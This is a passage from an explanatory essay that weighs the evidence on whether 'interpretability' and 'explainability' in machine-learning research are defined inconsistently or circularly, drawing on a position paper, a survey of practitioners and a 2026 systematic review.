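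Rudin's distinction has not spread far. *Position* keeps interpretable models separate from explanations added afterwards, but its search for those papers had to include "interpretability" as well as "explainability", because many papers use "interpretability" for work on explaining finished models.

The second kind of evidence is the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, who described a recent project in which they used an explanation method. Eight did not know which method to choose, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. *Position* connects both problems to missing definitions, though the number of methods could also cause the first, since the respondents named 40. Still, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. *Position* acknowledges that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Some users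 are also enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

*Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, a 2026 systematic review by Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis, is the most direct study of the definitions. They broke published definitions into small units of meaning and sorted the recurring ones under four headings: the AI system (such as a model's inner workings), the human user, the interaction between them, and the context (such as time pressure). They conclude that the literature does not cleanly separate interpretability from explainability, and that the two are better seen as overlapping regions of a larger space of concepts.

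Two words can overlap in meaning without being defined in terms of each other. "Sofa" and "bed" overlap, since some sofas fold out into beds, but a dictionary can define each without the other. Similarly, seven people who treat two words as synonyms have not defined either word by the other. The three studies show that usage is inconsistent, which can do harm even when every definition is sound. If a regulator asks for an "interpretation" in Broniatowski's sense and a developer sends a description of the model's internals, the regulator does not get what it asked for, even though neither of them used a circular definition.

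There is much less evidence that circularity itself does harm. *Position* lists "circular or undefined goals" as a common pitfall in its checklist for papers, but this is advice, not a measured effect. None of the three studies compared people who used circular definitions with people who used other definitions. An experiment could give one group of researchers the circular pair of definitions and another group a definition with a testable target, ask both to classify the same rules, and count how often the members of each group agree. Researchers given the circular pair might agree just as often, because they already share examples such as small decision trees. Large trees and the rule "approve whenever there is a guarantor" would be a better test, since shared examples don't settle those cases.
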